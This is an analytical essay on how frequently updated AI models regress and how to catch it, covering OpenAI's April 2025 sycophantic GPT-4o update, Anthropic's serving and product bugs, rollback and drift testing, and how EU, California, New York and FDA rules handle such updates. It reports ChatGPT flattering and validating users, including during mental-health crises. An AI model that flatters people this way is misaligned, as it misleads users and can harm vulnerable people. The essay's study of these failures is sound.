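OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

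By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable, so some people were probably still using the bad version on Tuesday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

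The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he was including GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the versions before it. The rollback therefore removed the worst version, but ChatGPT was still sycophantic, and OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o as the default model until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. We can't tell from their reporting how many of these crises a less sycophantic model would have prevented.

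### What probably caused the sycophancy

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. The primary reward scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are

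$$\text{frank} = 0.8 - 0.5w \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The flattering answer wins once the biased reward's weight $w$ is above one third. At a weight of 20%, the frank answer still wins, 0.70 to 0.58. A second change that gave 20% to another reward with the same bias would also pass if tested alone. With both changes, the biased rewards have 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins, 0.66 to 0.60.

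Small effects can also add up even when no single one is noticeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 40 reinforcement learning runs, 20 that emphasised a value, such as mentorship, and 20 that suppressed one. On a sycophancy scale from 0 to 6, 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value ended above the neutral baseline of 2.61, and all 20 that suppressed one ended below it. But for 38 of the 40, the confidence interval overlapped the baseline's, so a team that tested one of these changes alone would probably have seen nothing wrong.

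None of this proves what happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal finding, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Repeating the training without the thumbs reward would test this directly, but neither account mentions doing so. If that reward was new in April, it can't explain why the March version was already sycophantic, though it probably made the problem worse.

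### What each check showed

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate updates and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. Offline tests, including those of behaviour, also generally looked good.

The warning came from staff on Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, who thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because vague unease is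 hard to act on, but a team that had identified sycophancy could have tested for it before the launch. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of their work was part of the release process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

A larger A/B test would have made the launch look safer. Suppose HH's worse advice lowered approval by 1 percentage point and its flattery raised approval by 3, for a net gain of 2. With approval near 50%, that gain is about 2.8 standard errors with 10,000 ratings per version and about 28 with a million. Neither result shows the separate effects of the flattery and the worse advice.

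Measuring sycophancy directly in a small sample would have been much more useful. If graders had read 500 random replies from each version and judged 5% of the old version's replies and 10% of HH's to be sycophantic, the difference would have been about three standard errors. OpenAI could have taken those replies from the A/B test it had already run.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

Besides letting behaviour problems block a launch, testing for sycophancy and offering some updates to volunteers first, OpenAI promised to:

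- approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch
- improve its offline and A/B tests generally
- give more weight to hands-on testers
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- give long-term satisfaction more weight in its use of feedback
- let users choose between several default personalities.

The best evidence is for the sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a sycophancy score for replies to realistic conversations, which OpenAI also used as a training reward. On the offline test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. These figures probably overstate the improvement a little, because the test is similar to the training reward. The A/B results are more convincing. OpenAI measured sycophancy in a random sample of real replies, which it had not done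 in April, and found it 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paid users.

OpenAI has since become less open about sycophancy. Neither its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor its *GPT-5.6* card (August 2026) has a section on it, though both cover emotional reliance. The company apparently still measures it, because Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that a research lead said an update to GPT-5.5 Instant had improved it.

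OpenAI has also kept much of its promise to announce small updates. In October 2025, it published safety results comparing that month's default model with the August version. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that the following February OpenAI announced an update that Altman called "Not a huge change". OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) still listed changes by date in September.

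The evidence on blocking launches is mixed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, but it released the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol despite a statistically significant regression in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. These conversations were deliberately hard, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during its online experiments. This decision is more defensible than the April one because OpenAI had looked for the harm itself and not just for user approval. But OpenAI doesn't say how large those experiments were, and a small one could easily miss a tripling in the rate of such rare replies.

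Users can now choose between personalities. It is unclear whether OpenAI has offered any updates to volunteers first, approves a model's behaviour before every launch, or gives more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Worse answers from the same weights

Users of Anthropic's Claude had similar complaints in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to three faults in how the company served its models, not to the model's weights. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that could make the system drop the most likely next word. An older workaround had hidden this bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

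The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 made it much worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same person tended to go to the same server, so some people had a bad experience for hours while others noticed nothing.

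Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing fault, whereas OpenAI recognised its bad update in three. One reason is that a fault affecting a small share of requests barely changes an average score. If misrouted requests scored 20 points lower, misrouting 0.8% of them would lower the average by only 0.16 points. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server would show no drop. Anthropic also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its tests did not show the damage, and that its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, which is the right remedy for a fault like this.

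Claude Code's decline in the spring of 2026, which came from changes to the product, was also hard to reproduce. The bug that erased the agent's earlier reasoning got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and daily use by staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Meanwhile, some users cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the same build as customers, and that changes that might make the agent less capable will get broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

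### Telling a bad checkpoint from a serving or product fault

The most direct way to find the cause is to run the same stored tasks with each combination of old and new weights and old and new product, where the product includes the prompt, app and servers. Each row below uses invented success rates to illustrate a different cause.

| Old weights, old product | New weights, old product | Old weights, new product | New weights, new product | Likely cause |
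|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 80% | 71% | The new weights |
| 80% | 80% | 71% | 71% | The product or servers |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 71% | The combination |

A team that tests only the complete new system gets 71% in every case, so it can't tell which part to roll back. Testing each part separately also works within the product, as Anthropic did when it tested its prompt line by line.

The pattern of complaints also helps identify the cause. A bad checkpoint should cause trouble wherever it is in use, starting when it went into service. In 2026, Claude Code got worse with both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which have different weights, while Anthropic's API, which other companies' software connects to directly, was unaffected. This strongly suggests that the fault was in the product. In 2025, the stray Thai and Chinese characters appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on Amazon's or Google's.

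Some faults are too erratic for one comparison to catch reliably. The compiler bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, the team needs about 60 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### What a team needs before it can roll back

To roll back, a team needs an earlier version that still works, along with its prompt, tools and settings. Storing old versions is cheap. Cursor's updates compress to a few gigabytes each, so a week's 34 checkpoints might take up about 150 gigabytes. Keeping spare servers and practicing the switch costs more, but without them a rollback can take a day, as OpenAI's did. The team also has to know that the older version is better. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it went back to GG. A team that discovers a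 new kind of fault should quickly write a test for it and run it on several old versions before choosing one.

Developers should label every logged output with the checkpoint, prompt, app version and server that produced it, so that they can match complaints to changes. Anthropic had trouble doing this in 2025, when negative reports rose sharply on August 29 and it didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Public labels also help outsiders. Lambert had to call the April model "GPT-4o-new" because OpenAI hadn't given it an official name. OpenAI now distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it served at the same time in different products.

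Alarms need to track the model's behaviour as well as how much people use it, because use went up with HH. Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code and discovered that it was asking needless questions. For a chatbot, a team could grade 2,000 random replies a day. If 5% are normally sycophantic, chance moves the daily figure by about 0.5 percentage points, so an alarm set at 6.5% would rarely go off by accident. To catch slow decline, the team should compare each day with a fixed reference version, such as the one a held-back group uses. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of distress. The first warnings came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them better than anyone ever had.

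Someone also needs the authority to stop a release or start a rollback based on a tester's judgement, including at weekends. That person's targets should not depend on usage, because a usage target gives them a strong reason to discount a vague warning about a popular model. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

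Finally, the team must deal with the data that the bad version produced. Restoring old weights doesn't remove the thumbs-up that people gave to flattery, and training on those ratings would teach the restored model the same habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit can spread through training data. A reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose, unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit still spread to replies without that personality. OpenAI found many such metaphors in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, and believes that training on a model's own outputs helps to reinforce its habits.

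In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. The company also removed the reward and filtered out training data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in Codex.

Flattery would be harder to filter because no single word gives it away. It is safer to use the version labels to set aside everything the bad checkpoint produced, along with any reward model or example answers that came from it. The team can later recover the useful parts, such as complaints, as examples of what to avoid. With near-online training, this has to happen quickly. In the five days from the start of OpenAI's rollout to the end of its rollback, a team on a five-hour cycle would have released about 24 checkpoints, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. It would have to return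 to the last good checkpoint and discard every update after it.

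## Matching the depth of evaluation to the pace of updates

The table below compares five published update processes, roughly from fastest to slowest. Jain describes Tab, Jackson and colleagues describe Composer, Nie and colleagues describe Meta's characters, and OpenAI describes how it updated GPT-4o up to spring 2025. The last row comes from GitHub's posts. "None described" means only that the developer's account includes no such test.

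| System | Time between updates | Scope | Tests before users get it | Tests once some users have it | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Suggests edits | None described | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Release tests, rollout stages, rollbacks |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | Edits files and runs commands | Evaluation suites, including CursorBench | A/B tests, monitoring of how often it edits | Pass marks, failed checkpoints, size of A/B tests |
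| Meta's characters | 19 to 41 days | Open-ended social chat | Benchmarks, reward-model comparisons, safety tests, red-teaming | Seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version | Safety results for each version, rollbacks |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Two to three months on average | Almost any request | Capability and safety tests, expert testing | Small A/B test, then monitoring of use and feedback | Pass marks, size of A/B tests |
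| Copilot's next-edit model | One to six months | Suggests edits | Offline tests, daily use by staff | A/B test | Underlying acceptance rates |

Systems that are updated less often go through more kinds of testing, but what a product can do doesn't explain how often developers update it. Composer can run commands on a programmer's computer, where a mistake might delete files, yet Cursor updates it far more often than GitHub updates a model that only suggests edits. Both of Cursor's products quickly get very large amounts of feedback, so Cursor seems to have set its pace by how soon it can collect training data, and to have fitted its tests into the remaining time.

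### How small losses add up

Suppose a team releases 34 checkpoints a week and lets each one score up to 0.2 percentage points below its predecessor on a test suite, because chance alone often moves scores by more than that. The permitted losses could add up to 34 × 0.2 = 6.8 points a week, so a model that passed 80% of tasks on Monday could pass only 73.2% a week later.

The team probably wouldn't notice the decline by comparing neighbouring checkpoints. It would need about 640,000 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 79.8%. Comparing the last checkpoint with Monday's would take only about 620 tasks, because the difference is 34 times as large.

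The team should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference checkpoint as well as with its predecessor. For example, it could stop releases when a checkpoint scores more than 1 point below the reference. If every update loses 0.2 points, the sixth would be 1.2 points below the reference, and releases would stop after about 30 hours. Measuring a 1-point gap reliably takes about 26,000 tasks, or somewhat fewer if both checkpoints attempt the same ones. A team with a smaller suite would still catch the decline, but later.

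The first rule allows a loss of up to 6.8 points, but a loss that large is unlikely. If each update were equally likely to gain or lose 0.2 points, the score would typically drift by about 1.2 points over the week. Near-online training may drift further because a flawed reward pushes the model in the same direction every time. Composer drifted this way when it grew more reluctant to edit code.

If the team replaces the reference every Monday, the second rule permits a loss of 1 point a week, or 52 points a year. It is safer to adopt a new reference only after a full evaluation and to keep comparing new checkpoints with the older references.

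Finally, the rule should apply to each important quality separately. If a suite has ten equally weighted categories, a 9-point fall in security and a 1-point rise in each of the other nine leave the average unchanged.

### Keeping the pace without running every test

Developers have several ways to update models often without fully testing each checkpoint. No public study appears to compare them, so most of what follows about their drawbacks is analysis rather than reported results.

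One option is tiered evaluation, which means running a short test suite on every checkpoint and the full suite on only some, as Microsoft's Copilot team does during training. Suppose the full suite takes two days and the team starts it every Monday. If the short suite misses a fault, the next full run will start 3.5 days later on average and take another two days to produce a result. Starting a full run every two days would cut the average delay from 5.5 days to three, but would require 3.5 times as many full runs.

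By the time a full evaluation run finishes, users are already on later checkpoints. If the result is bad, the team has to find the update that caused it. It can test a checkpoint from the middle of the week, see whether the fault is already there, and keep halving the range. This finds one bad update among 34 in at most six tests, which can be short because they only repeat the failed tasks. The method works poorly if many updates each contributed a little to the fault.

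A team can also limit how far each update moves the model. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the reward, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and a reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the new model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. The penalty slows improvement, including the repair of known faults.

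The penalty is also a poor guard against rare harms. Suppose an update raises the share of replies that start with "Sure" from 10% to 50%. If nothing else changes, the divergence is about 0.51. Now suppose 1 request in 10,000 is about mixing two medicines, and an update raises the chance of a dangerous answer to those requests from 1% to 99%. The divergence is 4.5 on those requests but only 0.00045 averaged over all requests. The penalty for the harmless change in style is more than 1,000 times as large.

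Nie and colleagues use a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints as the reference, so it follows the model as it changes. The penalty then limits how fast the model moves, but not how far it can get from its starting point. Suppose each round moves a model one unit in the same direction, then moves the reference a tenth of the way towards it. The gap between them never exceeds 10 units, but after 100 rounds the model is 100 units from its starting point. Meta has some protection against this drift because it appears to start training each version from Llama 3.1. A near-online loop that continues from its last checkpoint lacks this protection, so it needs a fixed reference as well.

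Developers can also reduce testing by narrowing what the product can do. Tab only suggests edits, so its developers don't have to test it for medical advice, although it can still suggest insecure code. But a narrow product is less useful. Developers also tend to add features to a successful product, and the existing tests may not cover them.

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Each version would have a narrower scope, but the total testing could grow. A hundred versions on a five-hour cycle would produce about 3,400 checkpoints a week, and each checkpoint would have about a hundredth of the traffic in which to find faults that a single shared version would have.

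Keeping some users on an older checkpoint can reveal slow decline in newer versions, but the team can't responsibly leave them on a checkpoint with a serious known fault. If the team fixes the older checkpoint, the comparison no longer covers everything that has changed. The group is also usually too small to reveal rare harms.

The last measure is automatic escalation, which sends a checkpoint for full testing when its behaviour shifts. Nie and colleagues track "artifact features", such as the number of emojis in a response or whether it contains a phrase like "I feel like". They compare how common each feature is in preferred and rejected responses to spot features the reward may favour. They also measure the features after each training stage to find which stage caused a shift. Simple features like these are quick to calculate, so a team on a five-hour cycle could use them too.

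False alarms are a problem if the team tracks many measures. With 50 independent measures that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of normal checkpoints would trigger full testing. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 per measure would cut this to about one false alarm every six weeks, but a shift would then have to be about 3.9 standard errors from normal to trigger an alarm, instead of 2.6. Even a well-tuned alarm can respond only to what the team measures.

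A team should probably be quick to pause an update after an alarm, because it loses only a few hours of progress and very little data. The current checkpoint stays in service during the pause, and its users keep producing on-policy data for another attempt at the update.

### The case for and against frequent updates

Cursor's engineers want to update Tab faster, and Jain writes that there is room to make its cycle much shorter than the current 1.5 to 2 hours. Apart from fresher data, the best argument for frequent updates is that small ones are easier to diagnose. If a fault appears within an hour of an update that changed one thing, that change is probably the cause. OpenAI had several possible causes to consider after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes.

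Frequent updates also fix known faults sooner. This matters most when every earlier version has the same fault, since a rollback can't remove it. Once a team has a fix, users might wait 40 days for it on Meta's schedule and five hours on Cursor's.

These advantages are much smaller for harms that take time to appear. If people realise after two weeks that a chatbot has made them more dependent on it, a team on a five-hour cycle will have released about 67 checkpoints by then, any of which could have contributed. A short cycle helps the team fix the problem sooner but doesn't help anyone discover it sooner, and discovery may take far longer than the fix.

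Changes can still combine badly when they are released one at a time. If OpenAI had released its April changes on successive days, each might still have looked harmless. One lesson OpenAI drew was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". OpenAI was mainly promising to tell users about subtle changes, but the lesson also applies to testing.

Frequent updates also make it unclear which version anyone has assessed. An outside evaluator who spends two weeks on a checkpoint will publish results for a model that is 67 updates old. The results may still hold, but a hospital choosing a chatbot has no way to check. The changes are also hard to see when every checkpoint has the same product name, as was probably the case with "Composer 1.5". Developers could partly solve the problem by publishing a version label for each checkpoint and how far it is from the last fully assessed one.

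Frequent updates are a good choice when users can notice faults within hours and undo the damage, as programmers often can. They are much harder to justify when the likely harms are slow, rare or irreversible. A developer can also train more often than it releases to all users. For example, it could give volunteers a new checkpoint every five hours and everyone else a fully tested one each week. The volunteers would supply on-policy data, but they may not resemble other users, and only a very popular product would have enough of them to fill batches of billions of tokens.

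### When the EU code requires a fresh assessment

To see how official rules handle rapid updates, suppose a large AI company has used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train one of the most capable general-purpose models. The company sells access to the model in Europe, California and New York, and updates it every five hours from users' responses.

In Europe, the company could follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text.

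The chapter requires two levels of assessment. The company must run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points it defines in advance. It can base these points on time, training compute or the number of people with access, among other things. It must also carry out a full assessment before it first puts the model on the market. This means identifying the systemic risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing any that are not.

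The company must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". One example in the chapter is further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

A single five-hour update would rarely be a material change, so the lighter evaluations would usually be enough. The chapter has no explicit rule on whether 34 small changes can together amount to a material one, and no numerical definition of "material". The most natural reading is that they can, because the test is whether the justification in the company's last report still holds. On that reading, the company would have to identify in advance which checkpoint would make the combined change material, and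 hold it back until the full assessment was finished. It could reuse any parts of the previous assessment that were still valid.

A company must also update its report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. The model updated every five hours would have had nearly 900 updates in that time. The company is exempt if the model hasn't changed in relevant ways, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

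That last exemption depends on a comparison with a safe reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and know of no other difference that would materially increase it. The reference model must either have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication. A company therefore can't exempt each checkpoint in a chain by comparing it only with the one before, which could let small increases in risk build up unnoticed.

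The exemption also applies to publication. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risks, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

It is less clear which checkpoint counts as the model. For risk assessment, the chapter's definition covers all versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and the widely used ones. Each checkpoint might reach millions of people, but only for about five hours before the next one replaces it. The company also has five business days to send the EU's AI Office a confirmed update to its report, and it would release at least 24 more checkpoints in that time.

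The chapter also applies only to systemic risks. Companies must consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter might not cover another update like OpenAI's in April 2025. Under it, companies should also consider public mental health when they look for further risks, but a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and flattery probably isn't.

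### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. In that report, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

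The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This lets the company in our example set its own trigger for a new report. It could promise one after any 3-point rise on a cyberattack benchmark since the last report, which would count accumulated change. It could also compare each checkpoint only with its predecessor, which the Act doesn't clearly prohibit, and would then almost never have to publish a new report.

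Two other definitions are hard to apply to near-online training. Under the Act, giving people access to a model doesn't count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A checkpoint that serves paying customers almost certainly counts as deployed, even if the company also trains on their responses. It is less clear whether a checkpoint counts as deployed when it goes to 1% of users for an A/B test.

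The other difficult definition is the compute threshold, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. If each update trains a trillion weights on 2 billion tokens, and every weight is used for each token, it takes about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A year of five-hour updates adds about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, a fifth of the threshold. A model that began the year just below the threshold could cross it during an ordinary update.

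Clearer definitions may take a while. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General make rules about key definitions, but the final version has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature. The definitions that the department must review include "frontier model" but not "substantially modified".

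New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same trigger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must publish a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In its safety framework, a developer must likewise describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

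For rapidly updated models, New York's law differs from California's mainly because New York could settle the question by regulation. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to carry out the Act. Those rules could require developers to measure change from the last version they reported on, which would close the gap that California's law leaves open.

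New York also gives developers 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The company in our example would release about 14 checkpoints in 72 hours and 72 in 15 days. It could hardly produce a useful report in time unless it had recorded which checkpoint was in use when the incident happened.

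The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. A company that runs reinforcement learning on someone else's model does more than that, and whether the law covers it could depend on whether the computing power the original developer used counts towards the threshold.

### The companies' own frameworks

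OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have voluntary frameworks for severe risks, which they revise from time to time. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly significant increases in capability. This is partly circular for the five-hour model, because the team has to test a checkpoint to find out whether its capabilities are unexpected. The framework addresses this with tiered evaluation, which combines automated tests that can run often with more detailed investigation where needed. It has no explicit rule for adding up small changes.

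Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did have such a rule in 2025. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The model updated every five hours would reach the six-month limit after nearly 900 updates, however small each one was. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, relies instead on reports about the company's overall risks, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months.

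When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it similarly aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 framework calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, but it doesn't put a number on either condition. If a model improves gradually, whether a new version needs another assessment would depend on which earlier version the company compares it with.

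Calendar rules suit frequent updates better than rules about the size of a change, because nobody has to decide whether an update was significant and a developer can't avoid an assessment by splitting a large change into small ones. But a dangerous change could go without a full assessment for months, so developers also need a trigger based on the model's behaviour.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

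The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different approach for medical devices, including software that learns from data. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in that plan without applying again.

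According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, a plan has three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including their combined effect.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could release any update that met both conditions, but no others. It would need a new authorisation to have the software look for tumours too.

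In principle, a plan like this could cover a model updated every five hours. The guidance covers automatic as well as manual updates and sets no minimum interval between them. But it recommends that the modifications be specific and that the manufacturer be able to test each one. Training a chatbot on whatever its users reward would be hard to describe that precisely. Tab would be a better fit, since its plan could specify the reward, the data sources and the minimum test scores.

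The 2022 law also guards against drift from one product to the next. A manufacturer can often get a new device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the existing one that the FDA originally authorised, not a version that has since changed under a plan. The EU code's safe reference model serves a similar purpose.

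The EU code requires a weaker form of advance planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, a company must describe in its report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. But the AI Office doesn't approve this description, and it doesn't exempt later changes from assessment.

With advance approval, AI developers would know which updates they could release without asking again, and outsiders could examine the tests before the updates began. However, it would protect users only from faults the tests can find. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan it wrote that March would probably have allowed the update.
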